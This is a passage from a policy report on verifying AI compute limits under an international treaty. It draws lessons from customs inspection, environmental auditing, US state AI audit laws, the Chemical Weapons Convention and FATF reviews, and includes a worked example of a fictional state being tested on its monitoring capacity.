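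Some inspection programs had disappointing results. In the Philippines between 1989 and 1992, inspections covered less than half of imports, and importers shifted goods into categories that were not inspected. Yang could not rule out that total evasion stayed the same. In March 1992, the government extended inspections to nearly all imports. Yang also points out that a government may hire inspectors to satisfy an international lender and then ignore their reports, and that the officials who receive the reports may be corrupt or unable to use them.

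*Committing to civil service reform* found that hired inspectors work best where the customs service already performs fairly well, and that on their own they are more of a fiscal burden than a solution. According to *Integrity in Customs*, governments sometimes hired them to work around corruption instead of dealing with it. Hired inspectors may therefore be least useful to the governments with the greatest need for them.

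A host government could use the same method for AI chips. An inspection firm could read the serial numbers at the server builder's factory, seal the boxes and send the list of numbers to the host's customs service, whose import papers seldom identify the chips. The inspections would have to cover every brand of AI chip. If they covered only chips under US export controls, as Malaysia's planned disclosure rule would, importers could switch to other brands, much as Philippine importers switched categories.

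Paying for these inspections would be harder, because recording serial numbers brings in no extra customs duty. The usual fee for import inspection was about 1 percent of the goods' value, which would be $100,000 on a $10 million shipment of servers. Such a shipment would hold perhaps 30 servers, and reading their serial numbers might take two people a day or two, so a flat fee would make more sense.

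### What an AI auditor can measure

Checks on auditors worked in Gujarat because an engineer could sample the same chimney with the same method about ten days later. A second auditor can similarly repeat a chip count, as long as the operator has not moved the chips in between.

Compute records are harder to check because two honest auditors who rely on the same falsified log will reach the same wrong answer. An electricity meter owned by the authority would help, and the technical checks on training runs would help more once they work on large clusters.

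Auditors have no settled way to measure safety procedures. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company tested its model adequately before release. An accuracy bonus would be a mistake here, since auditors would learn to write whatever they expected the second auditor to write. The law could instead have auditors check facts that anyone can confirm, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised, on the version it released, before the release date.

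The clustering of readings just below the limit in Gujarat also suggests a simple check on compute certificates. If a treaty set a limit of 10^25 FLOP and many developers certified runs of about 9 × 10^24, the authority could examine those certificates first. The pattern would not be proof that they were false, because a developer can legally plan a run to finish just under the limit.

### American audit rules

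Illinois has passed the first US law that requires AI companies to have independent audits. Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), large frontier developers will need an annual audit starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. The developer's duties under the Act include risk assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so auditors will check safety procedures, not chips.

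In Illinois, the auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California's and New York's frontier AI laws only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

In Illinois, the developer hires and pays its own auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. The auditor in Illinois may not have any other financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules forbid the crudest kind of bribe, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

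The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The state's access is much weaker. DLA Piper (2026) found nothing in the law that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep each report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. Without the full report, officials would struggle to tell whether the auditor had done the work properly.

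California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing together, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets up a voluntary system in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI models, according to a press release from the California State Senate. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. In the version that CalMatters summarized before the signing, a state agency could investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. That version also barred audit firms from punishing employees who reported wrongdoing.

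The registry may apply to few audits at first. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of AB 1405 covered only audits that state law requires, and California's frontier AI law requires none. That version also defined an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model. If the final law kept this definition, a firm that only counted chips would not qualify as an auditor.

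*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is nationwide but voluntary. Each company agreed to have technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies being audited will meet to write the standards themselves, and they will presumably choose the auditors who apply them.

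### Evaluators who work inside the company

Two of the signatories had already promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An evaluator who is present all year could notice a large training run while it was happening, whereas an annual auditor might see only the files the company had prepared for the visit.

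The terms on which evaluators work matter more than whether they work in the company's offices. A treaty authority would want to know who selects the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can speak to officials without the company's permission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, but they are government employees, and it moves them to other sites after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An authority should count a company's embedded evaluators as inspectors only if their contracts give them similar independence.

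### Whether there are enough auditors

AI auditors have no settled qualification, so any count of them would depend on what they were supposed to audit. People to count chips should be fairly easy to find. Accounting firms already check companies' inventory, and a data center technician could teach the firms' staff to identify a chip in a running server.

Few people can judge a frontier developer's compute records or safety tests, and private audit firms would have to compete with developers and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to hire them.

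Demand for auditors could also be small. If ten developers each needed four specialists for three months a year, the audits would take the equivalent of ten full-time specialists. Illinois can probably find that many, but it may have trouble finding independent ones, since many will have learned the work at a frontier developer and may still own shares in it.

A small number of audit firms would also weaken random assignment. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If a country had only three, an operator would soon know them all, and the authority might hesitate to disqualify a firm that did a third of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's books. That would suit frontier developers better than data centers, where a new team could count the chips without knowing the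 site's history.

### What the government has to do itself

The authority should decide who may work as an auditor, and should test applicants' skills as well as read their résumés. It could ask them to check a practice rack in which officials have swapped a few chips. It should assign each operator an auditor at random, excluding firms with ties to that operator, and pay auditors from a levy on all operators. An operator could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement.

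Re-audits would need far fewer inspectors than visiting every site. In the earlier example of 50 sites with two visits a year, the authority needed 14 inspectors. If private auditors made those 100 visits and the authority repeated 20 of them, its own work would be:

20 visits × 4 people × 6 days = 480 person-days

The government would then need three inspectors instead of 14, but the auditors would still have to do 2,400 person-days of work. If they charged $1,000 a day, the bill would be $2.4 million, or $48,000 per site. Employing the other 11 inspectors would cost only $660,000, at $60,000 each. Private auditors are therefore mainly useful to a government that needs people quickly or cannot get around its own hiring rules.

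Repeating a fifth of the visits works better against habitual cheating than against a single lie. If every re-audit exposed a false report, an auditor who filed ten would have an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

An auditor who filed only one false report would have a 20 percent chance of being caught. If an operator offered $500,000 for it, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million for the auditor to expect to lose money by accepting. A small audit firm might be unable to pay that much, so the law should make the operator liable as well. The authority should also punish small breaches of a treaty limit, since Gujarat's regulator was lenient with plants slightly over the pollution limit, and the new audits did little to bring those plants under it.

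The law should require auditors to send their full reports to the authority and the operator at the same time, which Illinois does not appear to do. It also has to deal with companies that submit no report. In Gujarat, about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, under both the old system and the new one. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and others risked the penalty. Government inspectors should visit data centers without a certificate before any others.

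## What happened to national implementation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires almost every government to monitor private industry. It has been in force since April 29, 1997, and has 193 member states. Many of the chemicals used in chemical weapons are also used in plastics, pesticides and ink, and private companies make and sell most of them. Each member government has to learn what those companies are doing, as it would under a treaty on AI compute, and report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's organization in The Hague.

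According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, Article VII requires each state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The state must also extend those penalties to its citizens abroad, name a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and tell the OPCW which laws it has passed. Under Article VI, it declares the relevant chemicals and plants every year, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants.

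National legislation matters more than the national authority, because without it officials can only ask companies to cooperate. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that legislation obliges companies to give the authority information and guarantees inspectors' access before they arrive.

### Britain's authority at work

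Britain's national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, and sets the strictest controls for Schedule 1. It also covers factories that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making weapons.

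| Category | Organizations declaring in 2025 | OPCW inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve and blister agents, with very few peaceful uses | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with some commercial uses | 9 | 0 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry often makes in bulk | 0 | 0 |
| Other organic chemicals, above 200 tonnes a year (30 for some types) | 66 | 3 |
| Trade and small quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | 253 | None |

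A fifth inspection took place at the site where Britain stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The authority also issued licenses to 11 organizations that produce, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals, mostly for medicine and research, and notified the OPCW of one import. Companies file through a secure online database. The authority sent the combined declaration to The Hague on March 18, 2025, about two weeks before the deadline.

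The annual report gives no staff figure, but a chemical authority can probably be fairly small because the OPCW supplies the inspectors. British officials collect declarations, issue licenses and prepare sites for visits. By comparison, the compute authority in the earlier example had 14 inspectors among its 40 posts.

Most British factories go years without an OPCW visit. At three inspections a year for 66 producers of ordinary organic chemicals, a company with one site could expect a visit about once every 22 years if the OPCW chose evenly among them. Worldwide, the OPCW's budget covers 241 industry inspections in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. The treaty therefore relies heavily on each government to get honest declarations from its own companies.

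Britain's act also binds ministers, officials and the armed forces, and Sims wanted every country's law to do the same. A compute law would need the same clause so that its limits also apply to the government's own data centers.

### A deadline without a penalty

Most governments were slow to pass the laws. By the end of 2001, only 59 parties, or 41 percent, had told the OPCW what measures they had taken. Sims reports that 82 of 150 parties had done so by February 2003, but only 42 had laws covering all the key areas. Of 86 states that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law enforcing any of the treaty's central prohibitions.

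In October 2003 the member states adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations*. States that needed help and states that could offer it were to say so by March 2004. All member states were to have the necessary laws by the annual conference in November 2005, which would then decide on "any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary".

That vague wording was a compromise. According to a leaked American cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, India and Iran had threatened to block the plan. American and Spanish diplomats then settled the language on the deadline and what would follow it.

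When the deadline came, the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) called the plan a success but acknowledged that a "sizeable number" of states still had work to do. The conference gave them about another year. If a state sent no information by then, the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, would consult it and ask it to "redress the situation", but the decision named no penalty.

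| Date | Parties | Had reported to the OPCW on their measures | Had laws covering everything the OPCW looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | About 144 | 59 (41%) | No figure |
| February 2003 | 150 | 82 (55%) | 42 (28%) |
| 2013 | 189 | 148 (78%) | 107 (57%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 184 (95%) | 130 (67%) |

The OPCW changed its criteria in 2013, so the counts of 42 and 107 are not strictly comparable. But the number of states with complete laws seems to have grown by six or seven a year in the decade that included the plan, and by about two a year since. The plan's deadline and the help that came with it may have sped up legislation, and the states with the fewest obstacles probably passed their laws first. At two a year, the 63 states without complete legislation in 2025 would not all have it until the late 2050s.

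### What governments reported in 2025

The 2013 criteria list seven "initial measures" that even a state without a chemical industry needs. They are legal definitions, controls on listed and toxic chemicals (including reports on imports and exports), prohibitions, penalties, the extension of those penalties to citizens abroad, a legal basis for issuing regulations, and a national authority. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position on July 31, 2025:

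| Measure | Parties, out of 193 |
|---|---|
| National authority | 192 |
| Any implementing legislation | 166 |
| Full domestic ban on chemical weapons | 153 |
| All seven initial measures | 130 |
| Full powers for inspectors to enter plants | 118 |
| The 2020 changes to the list of chemicals | 82 |

Only Somalia had no national authority. This is weak evidence of monitoring, because 26 other states had named an authority but reported no law for it to apply. The figure of 118 makes the problem look worse than it is, because only states with plants to declare need powers of entry.

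When a treaty's technical lists change, domestic law may not keep up, as happened with the 2020 changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those changes added the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1 after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, and bound every party from June 7, 2020. Some countries copy the treaty's list into a statute or regulation, which they then have to amend. Others refer to the list as it stands in the treaty, so their law can change automatically. Only 82 parties, including some of each kind, had laws that covered the changes. Another 12 were making amendments, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not said whether they had.

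AI chips change much faster than nerve agents, so a compute law that named chip models would be out of date within a year or two. If the country's constitution allows it, the law could instead refer to a treaty annex, so that changes to the annex would apply without a new vote in parliament.

All of these figures rely on what governments tell the OPCW. When a state doesn't reply, the secretariat generally leaves its status unchanged, and 57 states did not reply to the 2025 request. Ten of the 130 states with "complete" legislation last updated their entries before 2020, and the entries for Kiribati and Niue date from 2010. Some governments reported less legislation in 2025 than they had before, and a few changed their answers after the secretariat asked about the difference.

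The number of parties that reported having full rules for making initial declarations about industrial plants fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Eighteen countries are unlikely to have repealed such rules, so the two figures probably measure different things or some answers were wrong.

The secretariat can check some of the claims because 159 parties have sent it the text of at least some of their laws. But legislation is only a start, and the OPCW's guide to the treaty, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), treats it as a baseline measure, along with having a national authority.

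Annual declarations are a better sign of whether an authority works. Of the 90 parties with activities to declare for 2024, 21 filed late, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium was a day late and Indonesia four months late, although both have complete legislation. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which host many foreign-run data centers, filed on time. Their governments can evidently collect reports from companies when they have a law, a form and years of practice.

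### Why the laws are missing

The OPCW gives several explanations. Some governments consider the legislation a low priority. In others, an election replaces the ministers who understood it, and the secretariat has to persuade their successors. Ministries disagree, or don't tell the national authority what they have passed, so some authorities don't know all of their country's relevant laws. Files go missing when officials leave. A few countries report having no one who can draft the bill.

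Lack of drafting skill comes last in that account, and the evidence supports this. Of the 27 states with no reported legislation, 25 had told the OPCW at some point that they had a draft. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have since abandoned theirs and plan to start again. Equatorial Guinea's entry, last updated in 2007, still lists a draft law under development. Money is not always the problem either. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino also have incomplete laws, and the secretariat attributes those gaps to priorities.

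Only 9 of the 27 answered the secretariat's 2025 request for an update, but the country list shows 2025 information for 16 of the 27. The secretariat presumably obtained the rest through meetings and other direct contact, including a conference for African states that April, so a treaty organization that relied on written requests alone would know much less.

### What the OPCW's help has achieved

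Secretariat lawyers comment on draft bills clause by clause. In the year to July 2025 they reviewed drafts from six states and held follow-up sessions with two of them, Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe. At the African conference, delegates from 23 states practised the arguments they would need at home, including explanations of how a prosecutor would use the law.

Another program brings politicians to The Hague when a bill is close to adoption. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, discussed its bill with the secretariat and presented a timetable for passing it. This directly addresses low priority and stalled bills, which drafting advice cannot fix. But the program hosted only one country that year.

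More experienced authorities also mentor others by exchanging visits. India worked with Kenya, the United States with Guatemala, and Malaysia with Sri Lanka. Malaysia could mentor another country on the chemical treaty, yet its government knew little about AI chip imports in 2026. The difference is probably experience, because Malaysia has belonged to the treaty since 2000.

The OPCW also trains officials in a nine-week annual course and uses mock inspections, in which a national authority and a plant's staff practice receiving inspectors. These rehearsals help settle details that legislation cannot, such as who meets the inspectors at the gate and which documents they may copy.

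It is hard to show that any of this works. The secretariat says only that it expects the mentoring visits to produce "noticeable advancements". In *NGO Joint Statement*, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) call the sharing of experience "highly effective" but cite no results. They also note that the number of states with complete legislation rose by only two in a year.

The secretariat upgraded the two countries, the Philippines and Samoa, after reviewing their submissions and existing laws. It credits closer contact with Pacific states for Samoa's improved status, but the changes may reflect better information as much as new legislation. Comparing states that received help with those that did not would also mislead, because the help goes mainly to states having trouble. A fairer test would be to invite some countries to The Hague, leave similar ones until later, and track both groups for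 several years.

The clearest improvement is in reporting. Fifty-three states answered the annual request in both 2014 and 2015, compared with 140 in 2024 and 136 in 2025. The secretariat thinks its reminders and follow-up questions may explain the increase. Since 2020 it has also run an online system, through which about 40 percent of the 2025 replies came. The system shows officials what their country reported before, so a new official whose predecessor left no files can start from those answers. A compute treaty could offer the same service from its first year.

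Even so, the Executive Council was still hearing a progress report on Article VII in March 2026, more than 20 years after the first deadline (OPCW, 2026).

### Does it matter where there is little industry?

A missing law may do little harm in a country with no chemical plants. Matching the OPCW's two lists supports this view. Of the 90 parties that had something to declare for 2024, 77 (86 percent) had complete legislation, compared with 53 (51 percent) of the other 103. Of the states with no reported legislation, only Kenya and Libya declared anything. Kenya filed on time, which shows that an authority can get some cooperation from companies before parliament passes a law.

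The comparison is biased, though, because a state that never asks its companies what they make will have nothing to declare, whatever they are making. Kuwait, whose legislation is incomplete, filed its 2024 declaration almost a year late, on March 30, 2026, so a week earlier the OPCW's list would have shown no activity there.

Toxic chemicals can also pass through countries without factories. VERTIC, a nonprofit that helps governments write implementing laws, points out in *National Implementation Measures* that a state must control the production of toxic chemicals on its territory and ensure that they change hands only for peaceful purposes. Sims urged governments to close gaps between their laws before terrorists could exploit them, and OPCW (2026) still describes full implementation as "in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts".

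Malaysia's inquiry into possible diversion of AI chips suggests that transit is already a practical concern. Chips could also pass through a country with no data centers, and its customs service would need a law before it could demand serial numbers.

Relocation strengthens the case for early legislation. Kenya became a party in 1997 and still reported no implementing law 28 years later, whereas a large data center can open about two years after approval. A government that waits for the first data center proposal before drafting a law could easily finish too late. States with no compute could manage with a short law that requires operators to register before they install AI chips and lets officials inspect, and they could pass it without a staff of machine-learning engineers.

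### Where the comparison with compute fails

Chemical industries change slowly. The number of British organizations declaring ordinary organic chemical production fell from 73 in 2021 to 66 in 2025, so an inventory a year or two old is still mostly right. By contrast, the world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, the stock would be nearly 11 times as large after two years, and a two-year-old inventory would miss most of it.

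Chemicals also have to travel to the buyer by truck or ship, which gives customs officers a chance to stop them. A developer that rents chips abroad receives only the finished model, over the internet and without passing through customs.

A chemical plant's operator generally knows what the plant makes, but a data center's operator may not know what its customers are training. A law modeled on the chemical treaty, with a yearly form for each plant, would therefore have to require forms from the data center's customers too.

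Chemical inspectors can test for traces of earlier work. One of the British inspections in 2025 included sampling and laboratory analysis to check whether the work at the site matched the declaration. AI chips keep no such traces of a training run. If the operator has deleted the logs and the model, an inspector who arrives six months later may find only chips doing something else. Inspections under a chemical law passed late can still uncover some earlier activity, but a compute law has to be in force before a training run begins so that the operator is required to keep records of it.

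## Testing whether a state can monitor, and telling inability from unwillingness

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mostly counts laws and declarations, and a country can have both while its officials miss much of what companies do. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gives each country one set of ratings for its laws and another for its results.

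### How FATF rates a country

Assessors judge technical compliance by comparing a country's laws and institutions with FATF's 40 Recommendations. They rate the country on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They judge effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate rating means the country needs major improvements. The country has to demonstrate that its system works (FATF, 2022).

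The assessors come mainly from other governments. According to FATF's *5th Round Procedures*, preparation for a visit includes reviewing the country's laws and identifying its main risks. CityNews' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026) reports that Canada's latest review took 14 months, including three weeks in the country in November 2025. Representatives of six FATF members and a regional body held more than 80 sessions with about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bilan du Canada en matière de lutte contre le blanchiment de capitaux* (2026). After a visit, FATF's members discuss and adopt the report, and the country receives a list of actions with deadlines.

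The visit can uncover problems that nobody would find by reading the statutes. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that Canada has a law against money laundering, but its prosecutors often drop that charge to secure a conviction for the underlying crime, which carries a heavier penalty.

The two sets of ratings differ widely. The last row of this table is a count from the ratings that FATF (2026) published in May for the first seven countries in its new round of reviews:

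| Countries | Technical ratings in the top two grades | Effectiveness ratings in the top two grades |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members, 2013–2021 | 85% | 43% |
| Countries only in FATF's regional bodies, 2013–2021 | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 countries reviewed, 2013–2021 | 76% | 21% |
| First seven countries in the new round | 93% | 56% |

The last row does not show that the gap is closing, because seven countries are too few and FATF has revised its standards and methods. But the individual results show that a country's laws may be a poor guide to its practice. Austria and Latvia each got one of the top two grades on 39 of the 40 Recommendations, but Latvia also got them on 10 of the 11 outcomes and Austria on only three. Different bodies assessed the two countries, so stricter assessors may explain part of the difference. Malaysia got one of the top two grades on all 40 Recommendations but on only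 six of the 11 outcomes.

The gap also appears in rules on identifying companies' true owners, which a know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to do. In the 2022 report, 52 percent of countries had adequate laws on this, but only 9 percent were substantially effective.

FATF's experience also shows that governments often prepare late for an announced review. Nearly two-thirds of countries finished an assessment of their money-laundering risks in the year before the assessors' visit, often too late to act on the findings.

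### A four-part test for compute

AI chips are easier to count than laundered money, so a treaty body could rely less on its assessors' judgment and more on tasks with known answers. No treaty body does this yet. The time limits and pass marks below are suggestions for a treaty that limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP.

| Task | Time | Pass mark | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all data centers above 500 kilowatts | 30 days | At least 95 percent of the sites the examiners know about, with their operators | Companies have no duty to report, or agencies do not share their records |
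| Reconcile chip imports with a physical count | 60 days | An unexplained gap, plus the margin of error, of less than 800 H100-equivalents | Poor import records, or chips leaving the country unreported |
| Find a new site that the examiners know about but the authority does not | 60 days | The authority finds it without a hint | The authority waits for declarations instead of searching |
| Reconstruct one declared training run | 30 days | An independent estimate of the run's size, with fewer than 3.5 million chip-hours unexplained | No access to the logs, or nobody who can interpret them |

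The second pass mark comes from the number of chips that a developer would need for a forbidden run. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 800 H100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The fourth comes from the chip-hours in such a run:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

The pass mark is about half of that because a developer could combine unexplained time at two sites.

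For the third task, a company opening a new data center could send its declaration to the examiners, who would withhold it from the authority for 60 days. The law would first have to allow this, or the company would be breaking its duty to report. The authority could still find the site in grid records, building permits or satellite images.

A test with one hidden site is weak because an authority that finds only half of hidden sites would pass half the time. If the test had five hidden sites and required the authority to find at least four, that authority would pass only 19 percent of the time, while one that finds 90 percent would pass 92 percent of the time. A small country may not have five new sites in a year, so its examiners would have to combine results from several reviews.

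Examiners should give notice of the first task but not of the others, because an authority that knew which run it would have to reconstruct could hire a consultant for the month. A government could also test itself, with its national audit office as the examiner. The audit office would need its own satellite images and suppliers' shipping lists, because the authority's records would omit any sites the authority had missed.

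### Testing an invented country

Tarvia is a fictional profile B state with 50 large data centers. Foreign companies own 40 of them and domestic companies own 10. Tarvia would get full marks on a checklist of laws, because its law requires operators to report their sites and chips, lets inspectors into every hall and sets large fines. But the national authority has filled only 26 of its 40 posts, and none of its staff are machine-learning engineers.

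It passes the first task. The authority delivers its list on day 28, with 49 of the 50 sites and all their operators. The reporting law works, at least for companies willing to obey it.

The authority does worse on the second task. Import and export records put the country's stock at 60,000 H100-equivalents, but inspectors count 58,500, with a margin of error of 600. The gap plus the margin is 2,100, more than the 800 allowed. The authority cannot say whether the missing chips have left the country or are in storage.

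The examiners have also not told the authority about a new 14-megawatt site in a former textile mill. The grid company recorded the site's connection ten months ago, and the authority has the right to see those records, but nobody there has asked for them. After 60 days, the authority still has not found the site.

For the last task, a foreign operator hands over its job logs and power readings within a week, as its permit requires. The developer claims its chips ran at only 12 percent of their peak speed. Nobody at the authority can judge whether this is plausible, so on day 30 the authority submits the developer's own total.

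Tarvia has passed one of four tasks. The results show that the authority could immediately request the grid records and start hiring or borrowing an engineer. They do not show why the government had not already done so.

### Two views of why states fail

Chayes and Chayes's account of why states fail to comply with treaties is known as the "managerial" view. On this view, Tarvia needs help, and punishing it would achieve little. States comply with treaties at a high rate, usually without any threat of punishment, which seems to support this view.

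George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged that inference in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that compliance is often high because treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They called a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise do. States gain more by cheating on deep treaties, so these treaties need stronger enforcement. If this is right, high compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence that a deep one could work without penalties.

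A compute treaty could be shallow for one country and deep for another. A state with no AI chips gives up almost nothing by promising to report them. Tarvia would lose money if it stopped a forbidden training run. A site renting out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each earns about $175 million a year. If a tenth of that reached the government in taxes and fees, Tarvia would gain $17.5 million a year by ignoring the run. With a 25 percent chance of being caught each year, the penalty would have to exceed:

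$17.5 million ÷ 0.25 = $70 million

Technical help would make Tarvia better at finding the run, but would not remove the $17.5 million reason to overlook it.

The record of existing bodies doesn't settle the argument. Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were late in passing laws that would have been little burden to them, which fits the managerial view better. FATF, by contrast, publicly names countries with serious weaknesses, and Legal 500 notes that being on its lists can reduce foreign investment. By 2022 FATF had named more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 had made enough changes to leave the process. The share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent.

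That looks like a success for enforcement, though FATF also works with the listed countries on detailed plans, so they received pressure and help together. Effectiveness remained far behind the laws, perhaps because a threatened government can pass a statute much faster than it can train investigators. FATF's thresholds may also matter. Under the rules in the 2022 report, moderate or low ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes could lead to closer monitoring, but only if at least two were low. Belgium's latest review has nine moderate ratings and no low ones, so it would not meet that threshold.

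A treaty body would therefore need both help and penalties, and some way to decide which a particular government should get.

### Signs of unwillingness

Examiners cannot observe a government's motives, but they can record what it does when it has a choice:

| What to observe | Points to inability | Points to unwillingness | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | Early requests for specific people or equipment | No request, or refusal of a suitable offer | A government may ask for help to gain time, or refuse it to protect secrets |
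| Access | Officials open sites and hand over files they cannot interpret | Officials delay visits or withhold files they already have | A contract or data embassy may limit what officials can open |
| Who benefits from failures | Errors affect domestic and foreign firms alike | Errors repeatedly favor domestic firms or one well-connected owner | Domestic sites may be older, smaller or harder to reach |
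| Progress after aid | The authority does better on tasks it received help with | Trained staff move to other work, and results stay the same | New staff may leave for better-paid jobs |

Access is the most useful of these because granting it takes little skill. A government that cannot interpret a training log or identify a chip can still give the log to experts and let them into the server hall. If it refuses, a lack of engineers does not explain the refusal.

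The third sign requires some arithmetic. Suppose Tarvia's inspectors failed to visit eight of the 50 sites last year, and five of those eight belonged to domestic companies. Domestic companies own a fifth of the sites, so if the inspectors had skipped sites at random, we would expect one or two of the eight to be domestic. The chance of five or more is about 0.5 percent, so chance is a poor explanation. Favoritism could explain the pattern, but so could a decision to visit the largest sites first, if foreign firms own those. The examiners should ask for the inspection plan and check whether officials wrote it before or after the visits.

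In every other respect, Tarvia appears to be trying. It has asked twice for a machine-learning engineer, and it opened the textile mill to examiners the day after they revealed the mill's address. The examiners could recommend an engineer for the fourth task and set a 90-day deadline for inspecting the domestic sites. The inspections need no new skills, so Tarvia would have little excuse for missing the deadline.

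Progress takes longer to judge. FATF checks a government's claim that it has finished its reforms. Bulgaria promised in October 2023 to strengthen its system. In June 2026 FATF made an initial finding that the country had substantially completed its plan, which led to another visit to check that the reforms had begun and were continuing, and that the political commitment to them remained. A compute treaty could similarly require a state to repeat the failed tasks a year after receiving help, with a different hidden site and a different training run.

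### Choosing to stay incapable

Inability can also be deliberate. A government that finds a forbidden training run has to report it, stop it and perhaps lose the operator. It can avoid all this by never looking, and then say truthfully that it knew nothing. Officials who choose not to hire engineers who could detect violations may never face the harder decision of whether to hide one.

Weak monitoring can also help attract data centers, since some customers will pay more for a site where nobody asks what AI models they are training. A small government may prefer not to discover something that would force it to confront a powerful company or that company's home state. If the treaty organization pays for staff training and equipment only while a country's monitoring is inadequate, the government has another reason to improve slowly.

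For these reasons, a treaty should not treat ignorance as a complete defense. The US chip rule described earlier presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data center will not answer questions about its customers. Similarly, if a state refused suitable help, left funded posts empty or denied access to its sites, a treaty could let the treaty body presume that the resulting failures were deliberate.

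The presumption could be unfair to a poor country whose inspectors keep leaving for better-paid jobs at the data centers. The treaty body should therefore apply it only after offering help, giving the help time to work and testing the country again. The government should also have a chance to show what it tried. Job advertisements, rejected budget requests and resignation letters would be better evidence of its efforts than a promise to improve.

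## Building the missing capacity

A treaty body can blame a government for refusing help only if it has offered help the government can use. A state with no law on AI computing power, no list of data centers and no inspectors would gain little from a course on auditing training runs.

### What to do first

A state starting with little capacity should first pass a law, then list its data centers, start recording chip imports, train inspectors, and finally audit training runs, because each step depends on the ones before it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects compute verification to begin with simpler methods such as self-reporting, because sophisticated monitoring built into chips would take a few years to develop and spread. It adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

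A model law would save months of drafting, and the treaty's secretariat could comment on each country's version, as the OPCW's lawyers do for chemical bills. It could be short:

- Anyone installing AI chips must register the site first.
- Importers must report each chip's model and serial number.
- Operators must keep job logs, power readings and customer records for five years.
- Domestic and treaty inspectors may enter at short notice.
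- The authority may share what it learns with the treaty organization.
- False reports and refusals carry fines.

A government has to require operators to keep records from the first day, even if nobody on its staff can read a training log yet. An engineer hired in the third year can still examine the first year's logs if the operator has kept them. Import records should start just as early.

How much of this a state needs depends on its profile:

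| Step | A: little or no compute | B: hosts foreign-run sites | C: home to developers | D: makes chips or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The short law | Adds permit conditions for foreign operators | Adds duties on developers and protection for whistleblowers | Adds duties on factories |
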